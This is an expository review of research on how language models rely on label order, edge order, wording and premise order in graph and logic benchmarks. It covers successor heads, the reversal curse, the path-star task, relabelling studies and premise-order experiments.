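That last step is a guess, because Gould and colleagues didn't test graph or reasoning problems. In such a problem, other parts of the model might easily outweigh the head's influence. Their account of how the head works is also weakest for letters. For numbers, they identified ten internal features that track the last digit, so that 2, 32 and 172 share one. Swapping these features often made the head treat one number or month as another, but this didn't work for letters or days.

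The ability to continue a familiar sequence seems to be common, but the mechanism behind it may vary between models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested three models with about a billion active parameters each on sequences of days, months, ordinals and numbers, and all three named the next item correctly 76% to 81% of the time. In two of them, the leading candidates for successor heads attended mainly to the latest item in the list, as Gould and colleagues had described. In the third, Pythia 1B, the top candidate gave 91% of its attention to the token before the latest item and only 7% to the latest item itself. To attribute a label-order effect to a successor head, a researcher therefore has to find the head in the model being studied and show that removing it changes the answers.

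### Learning to continue a solution without planning it

In supervised training on worked solutions, also called teacher forcing, the model always sees the correct earlier tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argued in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that this can teach a model to continue a solution someone else has started without teaching it how to start one.

They demonstrated this on a very simple kind of graph, the path-star, in which several separate arms lead away from a start node. Take three arms that start at node 7:

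7 → 2 → 9 → 4
7 → 5 → 1 → 8
7 → 3 → 6 → 0

The prompt lists all the edges in shuffled order, and the task is to write the path from 7 to 8, which is 7, 5, 1, 8. Under teacher forcing, the model is given "7, 5" when it predicts the 1, so it only has to find the edge that leads out of 5. The same lookup then gives the 8, and neither lookup uses the goal. Only the 5 is hard to predict, because three edges leave node 7 and the model has to trace the path back from 8 to pick the right one.

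Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup the Clever Hans cheat because the model relies on the earlier solution tokens it is given in training, much as the horse Clever Hans relied on cues from his questioner. Once a model has learned the lookup, it can learn nothing more from most of the solution. It has to learn the whole backward search from the single token at the start, where one wrong step in the search is as bad as getting every step wrong.

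Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models until they fitted 200,000 such problems perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the right path about 1/d of the time, where d is the number of arms, which is the rate expected from guessing an arm. The result held for a small transformer trained from scratch, for GPT-2 Large, which had been pretrained on ordinary text, and for Mamba, which has a different architecture. To confirm that the models were using the lookup, the researchers gave them a randomly chosen first step. The models then followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

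One experiment kept the graphs and paths the same and changed only the direction in which the solution was written. When the training solutions ran from the goal back to the start (8, 1, 5, 7), the task became easy, even for models trained from scratch, because each step was now a lookup with only one possible result. The order of the tokens in the solution therefore decided whether the models learned the task.

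Bachmann and Nagarajan numbered the nodes at random, so this is not a case of label order. The lookup works only while the model is given the correct earlier tokens, and it fails as soon as the model has to write the path itself, so it doesn't raise test scores the way the shortcuts in the previous section do.

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured that the problem would also affect harder tasks that need planning, such as writing a story. Frydenlund (2025) disputes this in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*. Small changes to the training data made the path-star task learnable with ordinary next-token training, at least on small graphs. These changes included mixing graphs with arms of different lengths and sometimes asking for a node partway along an arm instead of the one at its end.

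Neither change prevents the lookup. Frydenlund argues that they supply easier versions of the same search, so the model can learn to trace back one step, then two, and so on. On this view, the original task was hard to learn because every training problem needed the full search at once. All of Frydenlund's methods worked less well as the graphs grew, and asking for nodes partway along an arm succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs under conditions close to the original ones. Both sides agree that teacher forcing teaches the lookup, but they disagree about how far the failure extends.

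Frydenlund also found that the task became learnable when the prompt listed each arm's edges in sequence, with edges from other arms mixed in between, instead of in a completely random order. Models of this type read from left to right, so at each token they can use only the text up to that point. They therefore need different ways of joining the edge from 5 to 1 with the edge from 1 to 8, depending on which comes first. Frydenlund trained these models from scratch on graphs alone, so the effect can't have come from a familiar order in ordinary text. A model's left-to-right design may be part of the reason it does better with facts in a convenient order.

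### What a model learns from example paths

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ALPINE*, analysed mathematically what a transformer learns when it trains on paths. Their setting differs from the path-star in that there is one fixed graph, which is never written out in the model's input. The model trains only on example paths, each preceded by its start and target, and then has to produce paths for new pairs of nodes.

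For a simplified transformer with a single layer, the score of each possible next node k is a sum of two learned numbers:

score(k) = M(i, k) + V(j, k),

where i is the current node and j is the target. The model turns these scores into probabilities, so a node does well if both numbers are high. Wang and colleagues proved that training keeps pushing M(i, k) down if no example path ever steps from i to k, and stops doing so if some path does. M therefore becomes a record of the edges in the examples. In the same way, V becomes a record of which nodes have appeared on the way to which targets.

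The record omits connections that can be found only by joining example paths. Suppose the examples include the path A, B, C and the path C, D, E, but no path to E that passes through B. Joining the two gives a route from A to E. The model has learned that A leads to B, but nothing in V connects B with the target E, so the model has no basis for choosing B. Experiments with ordinary transformers of up to six layers agreed with this. On graphs of 100 to 500 nodes, accuracy was mostly much lower for pairs that a model could connect only by joining pieces of several example paths.

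The analysis also gives an exact form to the idea that models follow frequency. The training loss is lowest when the probability of each next node equals its share in the examples:

P(next = k | current = i, target = j) = N(i, j, k) / N(i, j).

Here N(i, j) is the number of times a path to j passed through i, and N(i, j, k) is the number of those times it went on to k. If 80 of 100 such paths continued to k and 20 to another node, the ideal predictor gives k a probability of 0.8, even if both routes are equally good. By the same arithmetic, if C usually follows "A, B", the predictor gives C a higher probability than the alternatives.

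But a benchmark normally puts a new graph in each prompt, so the model has to read the edges from the prompt instead of recalling them from training. Wang and colleagues list that case as future work. They also trained their models from scratch, with each node as a separate symbol, so the models hadn't learned from earlier text that 5 comes after 4. *ALPINE* explains how counts in the training data can produce a preference, but it doesn't show that pretraining on ordinary text makes a model prefer alphabetical paths.

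### Experiments that change the order of the training text

The best way to test whether an order in the training text causes a preference is to change the order and retrain the model. Researchers have done this for step order and for direction.

An and colleagues tested how the order of steps in training data affects learning, using two tasks. In the first, models multiplied two four-digit numbers and proved the result step by step. The training set had a million problems and came in three versions: one with the steps in natural order followed by the answer, one with the steps reversed and the answer still last, and one with the answer first, then the reversed steps. Models trained on the first version learned the task far more efficiently. Those trained on the second solved few test problems, and those trained on the third solved none. In the second task, proving theorems in a simple logic,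 the natural order gave an 11 percent higher success rate than the reversed one.

An and colleagues propose two causes. The first is that a model can't use steps it hasn't reached yet, so if the answer comes first, the model has to produce it without the working. The second is that the model relies on earlier text that is irrelevant to the step it is predicting. For example, the first step of each multiplication splits up a number, such as 2345 into 2 × 1000 + 3 × 100 + 4 × 10 + 5 × 1, and depends only on the question. When this step came first, pretrained models learned it almost perfectly within 2,500 training steps. When it came last, after the answer and all the other steps, models took much longer to learn it, apparently because they at first relied on the text in between to predict it.

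An and colleagues conclude that bias in the pretraining data "is not the major cause" of the effect. Pretraining could have accustomed the models to proofs in the natural order, so they replaced Gemma-2B's learned parameters with random ones and trained it on the multiplication problems alone. The natural order still gave much better results.

That is a good control for the question they asked, but they ran it only once for each version, on a single task. It shows that the effect can arise without pretraining, but it doesn't measure how much pretraining adds in a model that has had it. We also can't use it to draw conclusions about label order. Some steps of a multiplication depend on others, which makes one order easier for any left-to-right learner to learn from, but the label B doesn't depend on A in this way. There is no reason for a model with random parameters to prefer A, B, C to C,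 A, B, so if a pretrained model does prefer it, it must have learned the preference from text.

For direction, the central experiment is by Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*. They invented celebrities and described them in short sentences like "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They assigned each fact at random to a direction, with either the name or the description first, wrote 30 paraphrases of it in that direction, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the result. Then they asked about each fact both ways round:

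| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the model had been trained on a fact with the name first and was then given the description, it assigned the right name no more probability than a random one. More data, other model sizes and extra examples of facts stated both ways didn't help. Each fact's direction was chosen at random, so the direction of the training text must have caused the difference.

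Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in facts that GPT-4 had learned in pretraining. GPT-4 could name a parent of 79% of 1,000 celebrities, but when asked about those parents, it named the famous child only 33% of the time. People presumably write "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" more often than the reverse, but nobody outside OpenAI could check the training data, so Berglund and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

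Changing the training method can weaken the effect, which supports the same conclusion. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did far better on reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared models with different training objectives on one such task and reported an accuracy of about 80% for GLM, whose objective differs from standard next-token prediction, and 0% for Llama.

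However, the reversal curse disappears when the fact is in the prompt. A model that reads "A is B" there can easily answer a question about B. Structured reasoning benchmarks put their facts in the prompt, so the curse can't explain a lower score on them unless the problem also requires the model to recall something from training.

### What would establish the cause

Benchmark papers usually report that scores fall when the nodes are renamed or the facts are shuffled, and conclude that the model absorbed the usual order during pretraining. The fall shows at most that the model does better with the original presentation. The preference might have come from a later stage of training, such as fine-tuning on generated graph problems that all number their nodes in the same way. The new presentation might also be harder to read for reasons unrelated to familiarity.

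An experiment modelled on the one by Berglund and colleagues could separate these possibilities for label order. Researchers would invent a set of names with no established order and train two copies of the same model on many ordinary lists of those names. The lists would be identical except that the names would always come in one order for the first copy and in a different order for the second. Researchers would then give both copies the same graph problems, with the names along the correct path following the first order in half of them and the second order in the other half. If familiarity is the cause, each copy should do better on the half that follows its own training order. Difficult names couldn't produce that pattern, because both copies would get the same problems. Varying the number of lists would show whether the preference grows with exposure.

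A positive result would show that ordinary text can create the bias, but a particular model might still have acquired it in another way. For models with public training data, such as Olmo 3, researchers could count how often each order occurs at each stage of training and test saved versions of the model to see when the preference appears. They could also disable the model's successor heads while it solves graph problems. If the advantage of alphabetical paths shrank and accuracy on shuffled names stayed the same or rose, that would link the preference to those heads. Gould and colleagues showed that successor heads drive the continuation of numbered lists, but they did not test problems in which the next letter is the wrong answer.

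## Node names in alphabetical or numerical order in graph problems

In many graph problems, the next letter of the alphabet is the right answer because a program named the nodes in the order it created them. In *Can LLMs perform structured graph reasoning tasks?*, Agrawal, Vasania and Tan (2024) gave models graphs as adjacency matrices and asked for the shortest path from the first node to the last. Their examples include the simplest case, a chain of ten nodes, A to J, with an edge from each node to the next and no other edges.

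The correct answer is A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H, I, J, so a model that ignored the matrix and listed the first ten letters of the alphabet would get full marks.

Now suppose the ends of the chain keep the names A and J, and we assign the other eight names to the inner nodes at random. Only one of the 8! = 40,320 possible assignments puts the inner names in alphabetical order, so reciting the alphabet gives the right answer about 0.0025% of the time.

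Renaming the nodes doesn't make the intended solution harder, at least for an ordinary program. Each inner node of the chain has two neighbours, and the path has just come from one of them, so there is only one way to continue. If a model solves the ordered chain but fails on the renamed one, a lack of search skill can't be the reason.

### When the highest letter always leads to the target

Most graph problems do involve choices, so reciting the alphabet won't solve them. Ordered names can still give the answer away. Take a tree, which is a connected graph without cycles and so has exactly one path between any two nodes. A common way for a program to explore or build a tree is depth first. It follows one branch to its end, goes back to the most recent node that has an unexplored branch, and follows that one. If it names each node when it first arrives there, an eight-node tree might have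 these edges:

A–B, B–C, B–D, A–E, E–F, E–G, G–H

The program named A, B and C on its way down the first branch, went back to B to name D, then went back to A to name E and the rest. The question is how to get from A to H. A model can answer it by always moving to the neighbour whose name comes latest in the alphabet. A's neighbours are B and E, so it moves to E. E's neighbours are A, F and G, so it moves to G. G's neighbours are E and H, so it moves to H.

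This rule works on every tree with strict depth-first names, as long as the path starts at the first node and ends at the last. The program finishes one branch before it starts another, so the last node must be in the branch it started last. The entrance to that branch has a later name than the entrances to the others, so the rule leads into the right branch. The same reasoning applies inside that branch, where the only new neighbour is the node the path has just left. The rule never leads back to that node, because its name is earlier.

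When the headings of an adjacency matrix are in order, the last 1 in a row marks the latest-named neighbour. A model could therefore follow the rule without comparing names, by finding the last 1, going to the row for that column, and repeating.

Random names make the rule no better than guessing at each fork. If A and H keep their names and the other six are assigned to the inner nodes at random, the rule is right half the time at A and half the time at the next fork, so it finds the path in a quarter of cases.

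Agrawal and colleagues write that their labels follow "a near-ordered sequence in depth-first traversal", so the rule should work on many of their trees, but perhaps not all. It works on a 15-node tree that they print in full, where the answer is A→M→N→O. Some rows of the printed matrix are shifted by a column (M appears to have an edge to itself), but the row for A is clear. A's neighbours are B, D and M, and the rule picks M. Once the shifted entries are moved back, it then picks N and O. A model using this rule never has to look at the branches that start at B and D, which contain most of the tree.

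The rule also solves the sample directed grid, a four-by-four arrangement of nodes joined by weighted one-way edges. The path with the lowest total weight is A, B, C, D, H, L, K, J, N, O, P, which isn't alphabetical. But only two nodes on this path offer a choice, so a random guess would have a one in four chance of finding it.

These examples show that a shortcut was available, but not that any model used it. A test designer can find out how many of the problems the shortcut rule solves by running it without a model. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (2026) reports such a check for neural networks that learn to imitate algorithms, using a rule that always chose the neighbour with the lowest number. On several types of graph the rule was right for 14% to 33% of the nodes, and in mazes for more than half, but it never got a whole graph right on any test set with more than 16 nodes per graph.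 Scoring only complete answers can therefore protect a test against a weak rule, but not against the latest-letter rule on a tree with strict depth-first names, because that rule gets every step right.

### What happened when the names were jumbled

Agrawal and colleagues suspected that models might depend on node order, so they included versions of the problems with jumbled node names. Of the ten problem types, four used chains and tree-like graphs, four used grids, and two were special problems. Some graphs had costs or one-way edges, and one type of grid problem had no valid path. Every type had graphs with about 10 nodes (5 to 15), and most also had graphs with about 20 (16 to 26). Only the larger graphs had a jumbled version. The prompts contained zero, one or three solved examples.

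The five models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and a version of Llama 2, all from 2023, so the scores are of historical interest only. Each model attempted ten problems per setting and got credit only for a complete and correct path. These are the numbers correct out of ten, without solved examples in the prompt:

| Problem | Model | About 10 nodes | About 20 nodes | About 20 nodes, jumbled |
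|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | GPT-3.5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Chain | GPT-4 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Chain | Claude 2 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Tree-like graph with several routes | GPT-3.5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Tree-like graph with several routes | GPT-4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Tree-like graph with several routes | Claude 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

Most strikingly, GPT-3.5 solved every ordered chain but none of the jumbled ones. Agrawal and colleagues also measured how much of each path a model got right before its first mistake. On the jumbled chains, GPT-3.5 averaged 9%, or about two nodes out of 20.

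With only ten problems per setting, smaller differences are weak evidence. GPT-4 made three mistakes on the jumbled chains and none on the ordered ones. If the names had no effect, all three mistakes would still fall in the same group about one time in five. Across all three kinds of prompt, GPT-4 solved 30 of 30 ordered chains and 23 of 30 jumbled ones. A split that uneven would happen by chance only about one time in a hundred. When the prompt contained one solved example, jumbling also lowered its score on trees with a single path from eight to two. On the grids, the models did so badly with ordered names that jumbling could hardly lower their scores.

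Scores were sometimes higher with jumbled names. Claude 2 improved from zero to three on the graphs with several routes, which may be noise. On the grids without a valid path, GPT-4 got four of ten right under all three kinds of prompt when the names were ordered, and four, nine and six when they were jumbled. Perhaps ordered names made it more likely to write out a path that didn't exist. Or perhaps it made more mistakes in following the jumbled grids and said that there was no path, which happened to be correct.

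Models also made mistakes when the names were in order. Agrawal and colleagues read through the answers and noticed that models often left out later letters, such as J, K, L and M, on the larger graphs with ordered names. They took this as a sign that the models had trained mostly on small graphs. That would be an order bias too, since a model that has seen many graphs with nodes A to H and few with nodes A to T would be less likely to write the later names. But they don't report how often models left out these letters, and models also make more mistakes on longer paths for other reasons.

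### Two descriptions of the jumbled matrix

Agrawal and colleagues describe the jumbling in two incompatible ways. According to the main text, "the adjacency matrix remains alphabetically ordered" and only the solution is shuffled. But in the appendix, the jumbled ten-node chain has the headings H, C, D, F, I, E, G, A, J, B, the 1s are where they were before, and the task is to get from the new first node to the new last one.

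The difference is easier to see on a chain of four nodes, C–A–D–B. Done as in the appendix, its matrix is:

| | C | A | D | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With alphabetical headings, as in the main text, the same chain becomes:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
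| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the appendix's version, a model can still ignore the edges and answer by copying the headings from left to right. Finding the last 1 in each row also still works on trees. The only shortcut this version removes is following alphabetical order. If GPT-3.5 failed on it, the model wasn't copying the headings, and its success on ordered chains probably depended on the familiar sequence of letters.

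The main text's version removes both shortcuts, but it also scatters the 1s in the adjacency matrix. In an ordered chain, the 1s form two diagonal lines, so a model can find the next node by looking one column to the right. A lower score on this version could come from losing the alphabetical order, the diagonal pattern, or both. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the drop at least partly to a bias from pretraining on sequential labels such as A, B, C. A drop on the appendix's version would be better evidence for that explanation, but it isn't clear which version the models received. Testing the models on both would have shown how much each change contributed.

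### Ten relabellings of the same graph

Herbst and colleagues ran a much larger test and kept the two kinds of change apart. They treat a model as a function f that takes a task T and a text S(G, ℓ), where G is the graph, ℓ is the way of naming its nodes, and S is the method of writing it down. If the answer is a number or a yes or no, a model that is invariant to relabelling satisfies

f(T, S(G, ℓ)) = f(T, S(G, ℓ′)) for any two labellings ℓ and ℓ′.

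If the answer contains node names, those names should change along with the labels. Writing π for the renaming and T_π for the question with its names changed, the condition becomes

f(T_π, S(G, π∘ℓ)) = π(f(T, S(G, ℓ))).

An ordinary graph algorithm meets these conditions automatically, except when several answers are equally good, but the design of a language model doesn't guarantee that it will.

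The test used 49 tasks from the Erdős collection, with 100 graphs for each. Herbst and colleagues randomly renumbered the nodes of every graph ten times, then sorted the edges by number again so that a shuffled edge list wouldn't affect the result. They also switched off random sampling, so any change in an answer had to come from the change in the prompt. They tested Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, two versions of G1 (Qwen fine-tuned on Erdős problems), and OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. Including the tests of edge order and format described below, they ran the models more than 1.5 million times.

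Relabelling lowered accuracy on some tasks, and more so for G1 than for the original Qwen models. In the matching task, the first group of nodes is always numbered 1 to x, and the second group has all the numbers after x. The model must form as many pairs as possible, each with one node from each group. The two nodes in a pair must share an edge, and no node can be in two pairs. To explain these results, Herbst and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on such problems can teach a model to rely on the two blocks of consecutive numbers, so that it does worse when relabelling breaks them up.

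A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose nodes 1, 2 and 3 are workers, nodes 4, 5 and 6 are jobs, and the sorted edge list is

(1, 4), (1, 5), (2, 5), (3, 5), (3, 6).

A model could go down the list once and accept every edge whose two nodes are still free. It would accept (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6), which is the best possible answer. Now rename 2 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 2, and sort the list again:

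(1, 2), (1, 5), (2, 3), (2, 4), (3, 6).

The same procedure now accepts (1, 2), rejects the next three edges, and accepts (3, 6). It finds two pairs, although the graph still allows three: (1, 5), (2, 4) and (3, 6). The procedure can also fail with the original numbering, but that numbering at least keeps each worker's edges together in the list and always puts the worker first.

Other results in the study suggest that G1 relied on more than the numbers. When Herbst and colleagues kept the original numbers and shuffled the edge list, the 7-billion-parameter G1 scored 7.9% on the matching task, down from 85.0% with a sorted list. The shuffled version still had the two blocks of numbers, so G1 should have done well if it needed only the point where they divide. It apparently needed the edges in a convenient order as well, as the procedure in the example does. Relabelling mixes workers and jobs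 together, which makes the order less convenient even when the list is sorted again afterwards. For this task, sorting the edges after relabelling doesn't completely separate the effect of the names from the effect of edge order.

Herbst and colleagues also measured how much a model's answers varied. For tasks with numerical answers, they took the gap between the highest and lowest answers a model gave across the ten relabellings of a graph, divided it by the range of answers for that task, and averaged the result over all graphs. A score of 0 means that relabelling never changed the answer. By this measure, G1's answers generally varied less than Qwen's, even though G1's accuracy had fallen more on some tasks.

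The two findings are compatible. G1 with 7 billion parameters solved 69% of the original problems and Qwen of the same size solved 34%, so G1's accuracy could fall further where it had depended on the numbering. On other tasks G1 was right more often, and a model that gives the right number for all ten versions of a graph also gives the same number every time. Herbst and colleagues therefore attribute most of G1's steadiness to its higher accuracy, not to a general indifference to names. On some of the hardest tasks, fine-tuning made the answers steadier without making them noticeably more accurate, so steady answers alone don't show that a model can solve the problem.

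### Edge order and format

Relabelling the nodes doesn't change how much work an ordinary algorithm has to do, but reordering the edges may. A list sorted by first node keeps most of a node's edges together, whereas a model given a shuffled list has to search the whole list each time it looks up a node's neighbours, or sort it first. Herbst and colleagues therefore expect that edge order could still have some effect on a model that uses a correct method.

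These are the larger G1's scores on three tasks, all with the original node numbers. The grouped list puts edges with the same first node together. The shuffled adjacency list gives the nodes in random order, each with its neighbours in random order.

| Task | Edge list, grouped | Edge list, shuffled | Adjacency list, shuffled | Adjacency matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 70.1% | 49.0% | 69.8% | 22.0% |
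| Matching | 78.4% | 7.9% | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| Counting edges | 96.4% | 87.5% | 14.3% | 10.0% |

The shortest-path scores fit the explanation about work. An adjacency list keeps each node's neighbours together even when shuffled, and G1 did about as well with it as with the grouped edge list.

Extra work can't fully explain the scores for counting edges. G1 could count the pairs in an edge list, but each edge appears twice in an adjacency list, so the model has to halve the total. Herbst and colleagues saw the same problem when they wrote every edge in both directions in a grouped edge list, even though the prompt stated this. G1's score fell from 96.4% to 16.7%, while that of the much larger gpt-oss-120B fell only from 89.9% to 83.7%. Halving a number is easy, so G1 had probably learned to count the items in a familiar kind of list and kept doing so when the list changed.

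Edge order affected even gpt-oss-120B, which scored 95.6% on the matching task with a grouped edge list and 69.7% with a shuffled one. *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs* (2026) reports that changing only the order of nodes in the prompt changed one language model's accuracy by up to 56.7 percentage points.

The format of the graph also affected scores. Herbst and colleagues wrote the same edge lists in the ordinary Erdős wording, in JSON, and as code for two graph-processing libraries, NetworkX and PyG. The larger G1 did best in the wording it had trained on, which gave its top score on 28 of the 49 tasks. The Qwen model it came from did best with JSON. gpt-oss-120B averaged 88% in every format except PyG, which was hard for most of the models. PyG puts the first nodes of all the edges in one row and the second nodes in another, so a model has to match positions across the two rows to find a neighbour.

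Herbst and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of each model's accuracy on a task across the four formats. The average was about 10 percentage points for the two G1 models, 6 for the two Qwen models and 3.5 for gpt-oss-120B. Fine-tuning had roughly doubled G1's accuracy but made it more dependent on one way of writing the problem. An earlier study, *Can LLM Graph Reasoning Generalize beyond Pattern Memorization?* (2024), fine-tuned models on one kind of graph problem and tested them on others. It also found that the benefit carried over only partly. When only the wording changed, it found what it calls significant transfer in 68.8% of cases.

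### Newer tests with other kinds of names

*GRAIN* (2026) compared four naming schemes on shortest-path problems: numbered names from v₁ to vₙ, random IDs, meaningful names, and a mixture. Open models did much worse with random IDs than with numbered or meaningful names. The paper concludes that these models rely on sequential patterns or meaningful words instead of the graph's structure.

Open models also do well with meaningful names, which don't normally come in any order, so the loss of a numerical sequence can't be the whole reason they struggle with random IDs. Random IDs may be harder to read, copy and tell apart. That would fit *GRAIN*'s finding that most failures happened while the models were turning the text into a graph, before they started looking for a path. Closed models, by contrast, did slightly worse with numbered names than with meaningful ones on graphs from real-world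 settings, so ordered labels aren't always the easiest.

A more direct test of whether a model can disregard node names is to ask it whether a graph and a relabelled copy are the same. *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure* (Thushalika, Kishanthan and Hevapathige, 2026) reports this test on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Given 400 pairs of different graphs, the models answered that they were different 91.5% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, prompt and format. Given 400 pairs made up of a graph and its relabelled copy, they identified at most 39.2% as the same, and Gemini never exceeded 0.2%. One version of the prompt explained that node names are arbitrary, which helped the other two models somewhat but made no difference to Gemini.

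A model that always answered "different" would get the same results as one completely fooled by relabelling, and Gemini gave that answer almost every time. Thushalika and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't include pairs of identical graphs with identical names. If Gemini had called those different as well, its errors would have come from a fixed answer rather than the new names. The prompts also didn't ask for written reasoning, and one version told the models to return only a label. Comparing two 20-node graphs that way is hard, so these scores are weak evidence of what the models can do when they work through a problem.

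### A cue that renaming leaves in place

Some cues in graph problems are unrelated to names or order, such as how often the prompt mentions a node in NLGraph's connectivity questions. To test whether models relied on this cue, Wang and colleagues built two sets of 120 questions in which it points to the wrong answer.

In the first set, each graph consists of several separate chains, and the question is about the two ends of one chain. A path connects these nodes, although each appears only once in the prompt. In the second set, each graph consists of several separate clusters with many edges inside them, and the question is about two nodes from different clusters, which appear many times in the prompt but have no path between them. A model that only counted mentions would get nearly every question wrong in both sets.

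Wang and colleagues mainly tested text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, with five kinds of prompt. The last column is the average of the two before it:

| Prompt | Ordinary questions | Chains | Clusters | Average of chains and clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 74.7% | 51.7% | 60.8% | 56.3% |
| With solved examples | 83.3% | 45.0% | 73.3% | 59.2% |
| With solved examples that show the reasoning | 85.3% | 40.8% | 85.0% | 62.9% |
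| The same, with five attempts and a majority vote | 82.7% | 44.2% | 83.3% | 63.8% |
| Question with an instruction to reason step by step | 66.0% | 92.5% | 52.5% | 72.5% |

The drop of more than 40% that Wang and colleagues report occurred on the chains. The largest drop was from 85.3% to 40.8%, when the prompt contained solved examples with reasoning. With that prompt, the score on the clusters hardly changed, although counting mentions should have produced wrong answers there too.

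The answer to every chain question is "yes" and to every cluster question "no". A model biased towards "no" would do badly on chains and well on clusters, which is roughly what happened with both kinds of prompt that showed reasoning in the examples. With the instruction to reason step by step, the pattern was reversed, as it would be for a model biased towards "yes". Averaging the two sets cancels out any bias of this kind. For four of the five prompts, the average is still 18 to 24 points below the score on ordinary questions, while for the fifth it is 6.5 points above.

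The model did worse on the special graphs under most prompts, and counting mentions may be part of the reason. It can't have been the model's only method, since no score came near zero. The chains may also have been harder because a model has to follow every edge to connect the two ends, whereas two nodes in an ordinary random graph are often only a few steps apart.

Relabelling the nodes would not have exposed this cue. Renaming a node doesn't change how many edges it has, so its name appears in the prompt just as often as before. To remove the cue, a designer has to choose the questions differently, for example by matching the nodes in the "yes" and "no" questions by number of edges.

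## The order and wording of statements in logic and ordering problems

As Herbst and colleagues argued about edge lists, shuffling the facts of a problem can add work even for a solver with a perfect method, whereas renaming the objects does not. A model may therefore score lower after shuffling even if it has no preference for familiar orders.

Here are the same four premises in three orders. The question each time is whether Rex is blue.

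| Proof order | Shuffled | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Rex is a wug. | Every fep is blue. | Every fep is blue. |
| Every wug is a dax. | Every wug is a dax. | Every dax is a fep. |
| Every dax is a fep. | Rex is a wug. | Every wug is a dax. |
| Every fep is blue. | Every dax is a fep. | Rex is a wug. |

Suppose a solver reads down the list, notes each new conclusion about Rex, and starts again at the top when it reaches the bottom. In proof order, it uses each premise as it arrives and finishes after reading four statements. In the shuffled version, it learns only that Rex is a wug on the first pass, then concludes on the second that he is a dax and then a fep. It concludes that he is blue at the start of the third pass, after reading nine statements, counting repeats. In reverse order, it has to read 13.

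The reverse order is the easiest for a solver that starts from the question. To show that Rex is blue, it is enough to show that he is a fep, and to show that he is a fep, it is enough to show that he is a dax. Working down the list this way takes four statements. Swapping the words "dax" and "fep" throughout would not change these counts.

A language model can look up any earlier token without rereading its prompt in passes, but it still has to find the right premise at each step.

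### Rules in and out of proof order

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on premise order, reported in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They adapted the generated logic problems of Zhang and colleagues, which have facts such as "Alice is fum" and rules such as "If fum, then wozz". Every conclusion was provable, but a model got credit only for a completely valid proof, not for guessing "true".

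The proofs needed between 4 and 12 rules, with 200 problems for each number. Every problem came in 15 versions, which combined five rule orders with zero, five or ten irrelevant rules. To describe an order, Chen and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of rules with their order in the proof:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Proof order has τ = 1 and reverse order has τ = −1. In the shuffled version of the Rex problem, two of the six pairs are in proof order and four are not, so τ is about −0.33.

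These are the percentages of correct proofs when a proof needed 12 rules and the prompt contained no irrelevant ones:

| Model | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.5 | τ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

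All four models did best when the rules were in proof order. PaLM 2-L got steadily worse as the rules moved away from that order, while GPT-4-turbo did better with the rules reversed than with a mild shuffle. Chen and colleagues point out that the reverse order suits reasoning backwards from the conclusion.

The mistakes suggest that the added search was only part of the problem. Models tended to apply the rules in the order listed, and when the next rule didn't apply yet, they often invented the fact it needed. PaLM 2-L invented facts in 8.5% of its attempts in proof order and in 30.0% in reverse order. Using the next rule on the list is a shortcut because it works perfectly in proof order but fails in other orders. The experiment can't show how much of each drop came from this shortcut rather than the added search.

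Chen and colleagues ruled out another explanation, that models overlook facts in certain parts of a prompt. They added ten irrelevant rules and placed the 12 relevant ones at the beginning, middle or end. PaLM 2-L solved 35.0% to 36.5% of the problems in proof order and 16.0% to 19.5% in other orders, wherever the relevant rules were.

Chen and colleagues also reordered the sentences of 220 word problems from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%, and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 67.3% to 51.8%. These drops probably overstate the effect of a typical reordering, because they went through the possible orders of each problem until one made a model fail, and used that order if it left the correct answer unchanged.

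Some of the reordered texts are also harder to read. In one, a man withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, gets home, spends half of his remaining bills, triples his money and changes it into $5 bills. The reader learns only afterwards that he had lost ten bills on the way home. All four models solved the original but failed this version.

These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so their scores are out of date. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (He, He and colleagues) addresses the same weakness by training models on problems with shuffled premises.

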